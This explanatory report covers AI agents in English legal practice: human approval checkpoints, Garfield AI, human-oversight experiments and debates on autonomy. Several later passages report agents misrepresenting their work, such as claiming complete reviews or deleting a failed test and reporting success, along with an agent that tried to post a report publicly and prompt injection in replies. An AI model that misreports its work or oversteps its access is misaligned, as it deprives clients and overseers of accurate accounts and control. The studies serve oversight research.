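### One unpaid invoice in three settings

Suppose a caterer in England provided lunch at a conference and billed the customer, a company, £4,800. Three months later the customer still hasn't paid.

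In the first setting, the caterer's law firm uses a chat tool that drafts on request. A lawyer interviews the caterer, gathers the order, the invoice and the emails, and uploads them. The tool writes a chronology or a letter, then does nothing more until the lawyer sends another message.

In the second setting, the firm gives an agent access to the caterer's file and an email function. The agent collects the records, builds the chronology and points out that nobody signed for the delivery. It then pauses for the lawyer to confirm the facts. It sends each letter only after the lawyer approves it, then tracks when a reply is due. The lawyer files the court papers, so this setting would also suit places that ban automatic filing.

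In the third, the caterer uses a claim service directly. The service takes the invoice from the caterer's accounts software, asks some questions, looks up the customer in the public company register and runs the claim. The caterer only approves things.

| Step | Chat tool | Agent with checkpoints | Claim service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interview the client | Lawyer | Lawyer | Service |
| 2. Decide to pursue the debt | Client | Client | Client |
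| 3. Collect the records | Lawyer | Agent | Service |
| 4. Build the chronology | Tool | Agent | Service |
| 5. Confirm the facts | Lawyer | Lawyer | Client |
| 6. Look for gaps in the evidence | Lawyer | Agent | Service |
| 7. Draft a letter demanding payment | Tool | Agent | Service |
| 8. Approve the letter | Lawyer | Lawyer | Client |
| 9. Send it | Lawyer | Agent | Service |
| 10. Decide how to answer the customer's reply | Client and lawyer | Client and lawyer | Client |
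| 11. Draft the claim and the list of evidence | Tool | Agent | Service |
| 12. Approve the court papers | Lawyer | Lawyer | Client |
| 13. File them | Lawyer | Lawyer | Service |
| 14. Track the deadlines | Lawyer | Agent | Service |
| 15. Draft the witness statements | Tool | Agent | Service |
| 16. Confirm and sign the statements | Witnesses | Witnesses | Witnesses |
| 17. Assemble the hearing bundle | Lawyer | Agent | Service |
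| Steps that people keep | 13 | 8 | 6 |

The three settings also differ in access and actions:

| | Chat tool | Agent with checkpoints | Claim service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Typed prompt and uploaded files | Everything in the caterer's file | Uploaded files, the caterer's accounts software, the register of companies |
| Most consequential action | Answers on screen | Emails the customer, after approval | Files a claim, after approval |
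| Level on Feng and colleagues' scale | L1, operator | L3, consultant | L4, approver |

Between the second setting and the third, the number of steps left to people falls by only two, but none of the remaining steps belong to the lawyer. The caterer now approves the letter and the court papers. Clients usually know the facts better than their lawyers, so the caterer is well placed to notice a wrong delivery date. The caterer is much less likely to notice that the claim leaves out something the court requires.

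A service can employ its own lawyers to make up for this. If one of them had to approve the letter, the court papers and the witness statements before they went out, the table would have three more rows, and people would do nine of the twenty steps.

In the second and third settings, approving each message before it is sent also protects against instructions hidden in the customer's reply, as long as the approval screen shows the full text, attachments and recipient.

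### Garfield AI

Garfield AI is a working example of the third setting. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, built it to recover small debts in England and Wales. Young had often helped his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase customers who didn't pay.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA, authorised Garfield as a law firm in May 2025. According to its announcement:

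- Garfield takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- It cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models.
- The firm has processes for checking quality, keeping client information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest.
- Claims get closer oversight during the launch phase.
- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

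Young describes the process in *Introducing Garfield AI*, an episode of Litigating AI, the podcast he now hosts. The user uploads an invoice and any contract. Garfield checks that the debt qualifies as a small claim and isn't too old (the limit is usually six years), then calculates the interest. The user chooses between a polite reminder and a formal letter, reviews the draft and has Garfield send it. If the customer still doesn't pay, Garfield drafts the court papers and sends them to the court electronically once the user has approved and paid for them.

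If the customer ignores the claim, Garfield helps the user apply for a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond. A customer who admits the debt may ask for more time to pay. If the customer defends the claim, Garfield prepares the user for a hearing. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports launch prices of £2 for the reminder and £7.50 for the formal letter.

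In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, an interview from August 2025, the founders say the system can exchange data with the county court, look up a debtor's accounts at Companies House (the UK's register of companies) and import unpaid invoices from accounting software. Language models read and draft, but a conventional program with fixed rules controls what they can do and enforces conditions such as the £10,000 limit on claims. The founders were also planning automated text messages and phone calls.

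Both the client and the firm check the documents. At launch, Young read all of them and told Legal Futures he would move to checking samples once he was confident in the results. Nearly a year later, he told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer still checked every document written with a language model before it was sent. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reports that no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work in Garfield's best-known case, which is hard to reconcile with Young's account. Young runs the firm and is probably the better source, although he was describing its general practice, not that case.

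In that case, a freelance HR consultant, Tamires Camal Taquidir, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which hired solicitors and a barrister and counterclaimed. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, Taquidir used Garfield to produce the claim, the response to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. She then decided not to represent herself. Young obtained some names from a barristers' chambers, she chose Dominic Li, and Garfield instructed him. After a three-hour hearing on 14 May 2026, the judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that she had paid about £400 in AI fees, which presumably doesn't include the barrister's fee.

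Li said the preparation helped to present the case clearly, but called advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the judgment is unreported, so what the public knows about Garfield's part comes mainly from Garfield. One win also can't show how much the preparation contributed to the result.

Garfield reports more than 600 claims started and more than £500,000 "recovered or resolved" in just over a year, or about £830 per claim started. These totals don't show how many claims failed, how often the documents contained errors, or how many debtors would have paid after any formal letter. Young's favourite example is a user who recovered about £7,000 after spending four minutes on the platform. That debt was paid after Garfield's formal letter, so the example doesn't show how well Garfield handles the later steps.

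Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change what Garfield produces, and that before long the human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". The first claim is weak evidence for the second. If a lawyer corrects only one document in 200, but that document names the wrong company as the defendant, the check may still be worth doing. Lawyers might also make few changes because they overlook errors.

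In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration. Many immigration cases depend on objective criteria that a program can apply. LawFairy told Thomas that its system flags the rest for human input, for example when someone has to decide whether an applicant is credible. LawFairy therefore divides the work by the kind of judgment a case needs, while Garfield's approvals apply to every claim.

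### Intake tools and agents that work on a firm's files

Garfield does its own intake, but other tools do little besides intake. Free Law Project's *How the Litigant Portal Works* describes a website for court users with problems such as an eviction or a small claim. Users can learn about their situation by chatting with an AI or browsing topics, then prepare and act. Both options use material that the court has set up for its own area. Such a tool can be useful without access to anyone's case files, so it holds little that it could disclose.

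Students at the Stanford Legal Design Lab worked on a project for a legal aid organisation in which an AI would collect facts from the client and draft a demand letter for a lawyer to review and approve. The project was not a service in daily use. In a step table, the AI would take over the interview and first draft, while the lawyer would keep the decision to send. The risk is that the lawyer would be approving a letter about a client whom only the AI had questioned. Reading the client's original answers beside the draft would reduce that risk.

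General agents do whatever task a lawyer gives them. Matthew Stringer, whose company Stridon advises law firms on technology, gives the example "Prepare tomorrow's client briefing" in a Legal Futures post, *From chat to Cowork* (2026). The lawyer names the client, the matter, the deadline and a template. The agent plans the work, gathers information from the sources it may use and writes the briefing in the background. It asks for approval before it sends an email or changes a record.

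Stringer estimates that such a briefing could cost £2 to £5. Ten minutes of a lawyer's time to check it would probably cost several times as much, so the saving depends on how quickly the lawyer can check it. Stringer suggests using an agent only for work that is frequent, checkable, supervised, limited in access and worth the cost. A chronology is only partly checkable, because a lawyer can check every entry in it and still not notice that one is missing.

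The same post distinguishes a single briefing from a "standing mandate", such as an instruction to keep the client briefed on a matter. Under a standing mandate, the agent acts whenever a defined event occurs, without a new request. In a step table, the entry under "starts" changes from a lawyer to an event, even if the other entries stay the same. If a customer's offer to settle arrives at night, the agent might draft a message about it before any lawyer has read the offer. The firm has to decide beforehand which events may start the agent and whether its messages wait for approval.

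Products differ in how lawyers reach the agent. Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) summarises a talk by Elliot Katz, the head of Mixus. Lawyers email tasks to Mixus's agents, which return work such as marked-up contracts and lists of issues. The firm can set approval procedures that apply to everyone. Because instructions arrive by email, the firm also needs to control who can write to the agent.

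In February 2026, Anthropic added a legal plugin to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. It later released more than 20 connectors to software that law firms use, according to Ambrogi in *Anthropic Goes All-In on Legal*. A firm that installs several of these may expand an agent's access from one matter's file to all the firm's systems in an afternoon. These accounts of general agents come from vendors or summarise vendors' announcements, and they describe what the products can do but not how often the products get a case wrong.

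### How far law firms use agents

In early 2026, a foresight report by the Law Society of England and Wales concluded that genuinely agentic AI was not yet in use in UK legal practice. Tombs (2026), who reviewed the report for a society of technology lawyers, says that according to the report, most talk of agents refers to ordinary generative AI working under supervision in structured workflows. It calls the marketing a "press release circus".

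The finding depends on a strict definition. On the page introducing its report *The future of agentic AI in legal practice*, the Law Society defines agentic AI as AI that sets goals, plans actions and carries them out without human instruction, and distinguishes it from "AI agents". Garfield wouldn't count as agentic under this definition, since a client starts each claim and approves every step. The caterer's law firm wouldn't count either, because of its checkpoints.

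NY Daily Record (2026) reports that in a survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products to lawyers, 16% of firms already used agentic AI, 19% planned to, 30% were considering it and 35% had no plans to. Furman reports in *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* that the survey covered more than 1,500 organisations, including tax firms and government bodies, and that 15% of them used agentic AI.

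These results don't necessarily contradict the Law Society. A firm may count any product its vendor calls agentic, including one that stops for approval at each step. The survey also covered countries outside the UK, and "using" an agent may mean a trial by three people. The figures appeared in early 2026, before some current products were released, so use is probably higher now.

General use of AI is much more common. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports on a survey published in November, in which 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share was 56%. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* put adoption at 94% in a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals. These figures don't measure how many respondents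 let an AI tool act outside the firm.

*Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal* (Warren, 2026) reports that 47% of legal respondents to the Thomson Reuters survey thought agentic AI should be used for legal work, and 22% thought it should not. The most common reason for hesitating was a general fear of the unknown, followed by the need for careful monitoring and oversight. One US lawyer liked prompting an AI and reviewing the result, but felt that agents removed oversight "a step too far" because they might act on the lawyer's behalf without a concrete review. An assistant general counsel worried about what happens out of the user's sight.

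A checkpoint before every outward action would give the US lawyer that review. It does less to address the assistant general counsel's worry, because a lawyer who approves a letter may not know which records the agent read to write it. Bajina, in *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?*, makes a similar point about solicitors who answer for work they had no real means to oversee. Bajina's company sells to law firms, but the problem exists with or without its products. The SRA has suggested logs that let a supervisor reconstruct what the agent did. For the caterer's claim, a useful log would list the places the agent searched, the records it used for each fact, and the time of each approval.

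Tombs also criticises the Law Society for treating AI as either fully agentic or not agentic at all, and expects firms to hand over agent-like functions gradually. A firm might let an agent collect records this year and send routine reminders next year. It would never have to decide to "adopt agentic AI", and a survey might miss the change, though the firm's own step table would show it if someone kept the table up to date.

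### Four ways the claim can fail

A lawyer or client who reads every draft carefully could still miss each of the following failures, because the draft looks fine. The table gives the checkpoint that would catch each one in the caterer's claim.

| Failure | Checkpoint | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices a missing record | Before anyone relies on the chronology, compare the places searched with the ways people really communicated | Whoever dealt with the customer |
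| An early mistake about the facts spreads | Before the first letter, compare a short list of key facts with the original documents | Lawyer or client |
| Someone misses a deadline | When a court notice arrives, record the date separately and name a second approver | Lawyer or client |
| A message goes out too soon | Just before sending, look for new payments, calls and messages | Whoever approved the message |

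Suppose the lunch arrived late, and the caterer's event manager sent the customer a text agreeing to take £800 off the bill. The text is on the manager's phone, not in the accounts software, the law firm's file or the documents the caterer uploaded, so none of the three AI tools can find it. An agent that looks for gaps may notice that an email's attachment is missing, but no other record mentions this text. The claim therefore asks for £4,800 without deducting the £800, and the customer produces the text at the hearing.

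A reviewer can look up a false citation but not a missing record, so it is probably best to ask the event manager, "How else did you communicate with this customer?" The answer may also reveal an unwritten agreement. Taquidir's case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, and the file could include that agreement only if someone described it.

Mistakes about the facts spread because each document draws on the ones before it. The caterer's customer might be one of two similarly named companies in the same group. If the AI tool picks the wrong one, it checks the wrong company's finances and sends the letter to the wrong office. The claim, the witness statements and the bundle then all name the wrong defendant. A lawyer who compares the claim with the letter won't find the mistake, because both name the same company.

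Long gives a related example in the interview with the American Arbitration Association. Garfield might find a company number on an invoice and treat it as the user's own. It then shows the user its interpretation for correction. This is a good place for a checkpoint, but the user has to compare the number with the invoice or the register, not just confirm that it looks plausible. The list of facts to check can be short: who owes the money, how much, since when and under what agreement.

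A conventional program can apply the six-year limit correctly and still give the wrong answer if a language model misread the date on the invoice. When someone later corrects a fact, the firm has to find every document that used it. A log of each document's sources would make that much faster.

A checkpoint can cause a missed deadline. Suppose the customer makes a counterclaim for £3,000 and the court sets a date for the response. The agent drafts the response the same afternoon and requests approval, but the caterer has just left for two weeks' holiday and doesn't see the draft until after the date has passed. Letting the tool send papers without approval would solve this problem but create a worse one. It is safer for a person to copy the date from the court's notice into a separate calendar and to name someone else who can approve the response if the first person doesn't answer within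 two days. The separate entry also guards against the tool misreading the date.

An approved message can go out too soon if the facts change before it is sent. Suppose the caterer approves a letter on Monday that threatens to sue a customer, and everything in it is accurate. On Tuesday the customer's director calls, apologises and promises to pay by Friday, and the two of them discuss next year's conference. The letter still goes out on Wednesday as scheduled.

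Young says in the podcast that some Garfield users routinely put a debt onto the platform once it has been overdue for a certain time, which makes the start of a claim almost automatic. They still approve each letter, but a routine based on dates doesn't take account of events such as a phone call with the customer. An approval that expires after a day would force someone to look again. Whoever renews it should check the bank account and ask the people who deal with the customer whether anything has changed.

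## Testing human checks and deciding when to remove them

An approval protects a client only if the person who gives it would notice a mistake. A step table can show that a lawyer approves every letter, but not whether the lawyer reads them. To find out, someone has to give reviewers letters with known mistakes and count how many mistakes they catch.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

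Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do programming work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The agent repeatedly asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

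The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a program checks each action in the user's place. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the other figures in the table follow by subtraction:

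| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the automated check and a person would have stopped 943 commands in this test, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. People were least effective on the commands that the automated check allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. They blocked only 5% of those commands. People might pay more attention if they saw only a few doubtful requests, but the experiment didn't test that.

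Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same person over time. Still, the drop is unsurprising, since people often click through repeated prompts without reading them.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for a single permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how many mistakes people catch, because most single commands are harmless and users may reject a plan because they changed their minds. But the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan, which they can compare with what they wanted, than with one command out of hundreds.

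According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point avoided permission requests by bypassing the checks or clicking "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Lawyers may do the same if their firm asks them to approve everything.

The experiment has clear limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The work was programming, and the testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped a test environment, whereas a lawyer who approves a bad letter has to answer for it. The published results also omit how often the automated check blocked harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

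Anthropic's data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

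The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approvals don't make people safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the automated check. If an agent attempted 20 dangerous actions a month, then at the experiment's rates people would stop about three, while the automated check would stop about eighteen. Whether the two it misses matter depends on what the agent can reach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

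In an incident at Anthropic that could easily have happened in a law firm, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. A lawyer approving the fiftieth "upload report" request of the day might not have looked at the address.

Some firms may have lost their approval steps without choosing to remove them. Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action by default, but auto mode became the default on several plans in August. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A small firm whose step table has a lawyer approving each action should check the setting. An automated check doesn't satisfy professional rules that require a lawyer's review, however many mistakes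 it catches.

### Trusting a tool too much

Clicking through requests is one form of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI tool's output more readily than its accuracy justifies. Researchers studied over-reliance on automation in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent people from following a faulty aid. So a memo telling lawyers to read AI drafts carefully probably won't be enough.

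Better AI can make human checks worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged job applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. They spent less time on each application and more often simply accepted the AI's recommendation. A firm that checks its agent's work less carefully because the agent has improved may lose part of the benefit.

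Evidence about lawyers is thinner and mixed. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on an AI draft without noticing three false quotations. But the expert in the Redgrave document review usually kept his own label after reading the AI tool's reasons. In the trial on default judgments, reviewers who used a purpose-built assistant were more accurate than those without it. Perhaps it matters whether the tool sends people to the documents or gives them a finished text to approve.

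Human checks also depend on time and staffing. Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026) retells a story from Zack Shapiro, a US deal lawyer. At 7pm the night before a client's deal was due to close, the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms. Within minutes, Claude had compared the demands with the deal documents and found that two of the demands contradicted statements the buyer's side had already confirmed. Shapiro says that Claude replaces several junior lawyers and that he alone reviews its drafts.

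The story is impressive, but it shows how much can depend on one person late in the evening. A junior lawyer who had spent three hours with the documents might have questioned the partner's reply, but in Shapiro's arrangement only Shapiro can notice what Claude missed.

### Fewer checkpoints, and a test for each

The difference between plans and single permissions suggests that a firm should have fewer checkpoints and give each one more time. Suppose a firm starts 40 claims for unpaid invoices each week, and its agent asks for approval 30 times per claim, for steps such as opening a folder, searching an inbox or saving a draft. A lawyer who spends 20 seconds on each of these 1,200 requests spends 400 minutes a week on them.

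The firm could instead let the agent read the claim's own file and save drafts without asking, and have software block everything else. Three checkpoints per claim would remain: the key facts, the first letter and the court papers. In the same 400 minutes a week, a lawyer could spend over three minutes on each of 120 checkpoints, which is long enough to open the invoice.

Whether the lawyer does open it is a separate matter, and planted errors can measure it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used planted errors to test AI agents that review files, and much of their method would work for people:

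1. Choose errors that would do real damage, such as the wrong company, sum or date, or a payment that the draft ignores.
2. Before the test, write down what each error is and which documents reveal it. Smyth and colleagues recorded every file and line that a reviewer would need.
3. Check that the test is fair. They confirmed that a model could find each error when it saw only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing once they had removed the error. In a firm, a colleague who knows where to look can do this.
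4. Mix the altered drafts with real ones, at a low rate. If half the drafts contain errors, reviewers will hunt for them in a way they normally wouldn't.
5. Count the errors that reviewers catch, and also the sound drafts that they reject.

Drafts altered to test reviewers must never leave the firm. Software should block them even if the reviewer approves them, and someone should correct them afterwards. Reviewers should also know that the firm runs these tests, though not when, because otherwise the first person to fail one will reasonably feel tricked.

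Over eight weeks, the firm in the example would have 960 real checkpoints. It adds 40 altered drafts, so one draft in 25 is a test. Here are some invented results:

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong date | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong company | 10 | 7 |
| Payment that the draft ignores | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 26 |

The reviewers caught 65% of the errors. With only 40 errors in the test, the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 78%, so a rise to 70% next time would be weak evidence of improvement. The gap between the nine wrong sums and two missing payments they caught is too wide to be chance. Reviewers can compare a sum with the invoice beside it, but nothing in the draft would alert them to a payment that arrived yesterday. More time or effort wouldn't help much, but showing them the client's bank record at the checkpoint probably would. The firm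 can run the test again to find out.

The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers found 13 genuine errors in the 960 real drafts. If they catch 65% of errors, the drafts contained about 20, and the reviewers missed about seven. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the genuine ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the reviewers missed more than seven.

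The firm can now compare the time spent on the check with the errors it caught. Over the eight weeks, lawyers spent about 53 hours on it, or four hours for each error caught. That is a poor use of a lawyer's time if the errors were clumsy sentences, but it may have been worthwhile if one of them named the wrong defendant.

If the reviewers had caught only four of the 40, the firm would know that they miss most errors, but not how often the agent makes them. To find that out, it would need a careful second reading of a sample of drafts before it removed any check. Anthropic responded to the 13.6% by replacing the human check with a different check, rather than letting every command run.

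### Written conditions for removing or restoring a step

A firm should set its conditions for removing a human approval step before it sees the results, because a busy office can easily find a reason to drop a tedious one. The conditions should cover what evidence is enough, what check remains afterwards, what would bring the approval back, and who decides.

As a rule of thumb, 300 correct results in a row make it likely that the true error rate is below 1%. After 100 in a row, the rate could still be 3%. An agent that sends 300 appointment reminders a month can meet the 1% standard in one month if somebody checks every reminder properly.

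An agent that prepares ten court claims a month would need two and a half years. Its vendor would probably replace the model several times before then, and each replacement would restart the count. A firm will almost never have enough evidence to remove the approval for rare steps.

After removing the approval step, the firm might check 20 random reminders a month. If the agent starts to get 5% of reminders wrong, the first month's sample has a 64% chance of including an error, and the chance of finding one by the end of the second month is 87%. If the agent gets 1% wrong, the first sample has only an 18% chance of including an error. Monthly sampling can be slow to reveal a problem, so it suits mistakes that the firm can put right with an apology and a phone call.

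Claude Code has a simple rule for bringing approvals back. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the product returns to asking the user. The rule applies without anyone having to notice a problem or admit to one. A law firm's rule could work on the same principle:

| Step | Remove approval when | Check that remains | Restore approval when |
|---|---|---|---|
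| Appointment reminders | 300 in a row were correct | 20 a month, at random | One reaches the wrong client, a sample contains two wrong dates, or the model or functions change |
| First letter demanding payment, in standard wording | 300 in a row were correct and the client has confirmed the debt | Software compares the name and sum with the invoice and bank record, and a lawyer reads one letter in ten | Any letter names the wrong company or demands a paid debt, or the model or functions change |
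| Court papers | Never | A lawyer approves each one | – |

Firms can use the option in the second row only where the rules on law firms allow it. California's guidance, for example, calls for human review before an agent sends client information outside the firm.

It is safer to remove one approval at a time. If a firm drops three in the same week and complaints rise, it won't know which one mattered. Somebody should also keep doing the step by hand now and then, since the 1999 control-task experiment suggests that people cope worse with a failure if they haven't been doing the work themselves. Doing so also helps staff remember what a good letter looks like, which they will need to know if the firm restores the approval.

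### What the agent has to report

With fewer approvals, people depend more on the agent's own account of its work. The agent has to stop when it is unsure and report what it didn't do, and agents are still unreliable at both.

Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. All the files fitted within what each model could take in at once, and nothing obstructed the work. The agents still left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

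Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted errors, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they hadn't finished missed 77%, but their users knew that part of the work remained.

Neither using a more capable model nor sharing the work among agents solved the problem. Smyth and colleagues compared models from two families and found that, within each family, the more capable models were about as likely as the less capable ones to present a partial review as complete. Requiring agents to share the work with other agents led them to open more files, but when such a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model.

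Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real programming sessions, with tasks of every difficulty, and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2%. In one, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. At that rate, a firm that gave agents 50 jobs a day would get about one such report a day.

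Newer models aren't always better at reporting obstacles. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that these two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading over time and making models behave as intended to become harder, and therefore regards similar scores as falling behind.

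Agents are taking on longer jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

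A lawyer who spends half an hour reviewing a job that would take a person 27 hours is spending less than 2% of that time on the review. The model also fails on half of the jobs of that length, so an honest account of what went wrong is very useful.

The figure may not apply to legal work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a lawyer's work looks more like these tasks than like repairing a program.

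Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also doubts that such figures describe real work. Naam calculates that estimates extending METR's measure to tasks completed 80% of the time are 33 times as long as what OpenAI found inside the company and 41 times as long as what Google found.

A firm can check some of an agent's report without relying on the agent. Suppose the caterer's file holds 60 documents and the agent says it has read them all. Software can compare the file's contents with the log and list the eight that the agent never opened. This check requires no legal judgment and takes almost no effort to run on every job. It doesn't prove that the agent read the other 52 properly. In 18% of the runs in which agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

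The firm can test whether an agent stops to ask when it should, just as it tests human attention. It gives the agent 20 jobs with something missing or ambiguous, such as an invoice that could belong to either of two similarly named companies, and counts how often the agent asks. The firm also counts needless questions on 20 clear jobs, since an agent that asks about everything brings back the original problem. Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, but Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

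### How much autonomy is too much

These tests help a firm decide whether to remove the human check from a single step. Researchers and companies disagree about the upper limit on AI autonomy, and whether anyone should build agents that work with no human involvement.

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people grows with an agent's autonomy. As people give up control, a mistake can affect more steps before anyone has a chance to question it. Nobody can foresee every situation an agent will face, and a person may know something the system wasn't built to consider. A less autonomous agent can still do most of the work, so society gives up little by stopping short of full autonomy.

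A false alarm in 1980 shows what such a person can contribute. US warning computers wrongly reported a massive Soviet missile attack. A system that responded by itself might have started a war, but officers checked other sources, found no sign of an attack, and stood the forces down.

The officers had independent information and a strong reason to use it, while the testers in the approval experiment were judging one line of text among dozens. The fact that most testers approved the dangerous command therefore weakens this argument less than it may seem. The comparison supports keeping people in positions where they can get information of their own, but gives little support to having them click "approve".

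Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice and don't rule out L5, the top level of their scale, but they think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. One reason is that simple errors compound. If each step of a 50-step job has a 98% chance of being right and nothing corrects mistakes, the chance that every step is right is about 36%.

They see two situations that might justify full autonomy. One is a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The other is work that people demonstrably make worse, for example because the information is too complex for them to follow. Document review may be an example, because the human team's decisions lowered the AI tool's recall in the Redgrave study. One study with one expert's labels is a weak basis for removing people, but it is the kind of evidence needed on this view.

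The same view can also justify giving an agent less autonomy than it could handle. Feng and colleagues note that people sometimes have good reason to do work a machine could do, such as to learn a skill. For example, a trainee who never drafts claims will have trouble checking them five years later.

Anthropic prefers that people be able to step in rather than have to approve every action. Its usage study offers some support for this. Between August and December 2025, its own staff intervened less often per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The approval experiment adds evidence that frequent approvals catch few problems.

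Neither result shows that monitoring catches more errors. Testing that would require planting errors in an agent's work while people watch it, and counting how many they stop in time. The result would probably differ by field, because a programmer can often undo a bad change, but a lawyer can't take back a letter the agent has sent, even after spotting a mistake a minute later. Stepping in helps only before an irreversible action, so in practice such actions need a checkpoint.

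The last position is that some decisions should stay with people however good the machine becomes. California's new statute takes this approach to arbitrators. The argument is that someone who loses a case or a home is owed a decision from a person who can be questioned about it and who bears some responsibility if it was wrong. A machine can't be ashamed, disciplined or voted out, even if it makes fewer errors than a person would.

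This position can mean accepting more wrong decisions. If a machine wrongly decided two cases in a hundred and human judges five, keeping the judges would mean three more wrong decisions in every hundred cases. Defenders of the position have to accept that, or argue that nobody could measure the errors fairly. Over-reliance is also a problem for them, because when a judge signs whatever the machine proposes, the decision is no longer really a human one. Anyone who wants people to decide has to give them the time and the documents to do it.

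The error rate isn't the right measure for choices that depend on what the person wants. Suppose the caterer's customer offers £4,000 of the £4,800 and hints at another conference next year. An agent may be able to predict what a court would award, what the case would cost and how often such customers come back, but the caterer should decide whether the money, the customer or the satisfaction of winning matters most.
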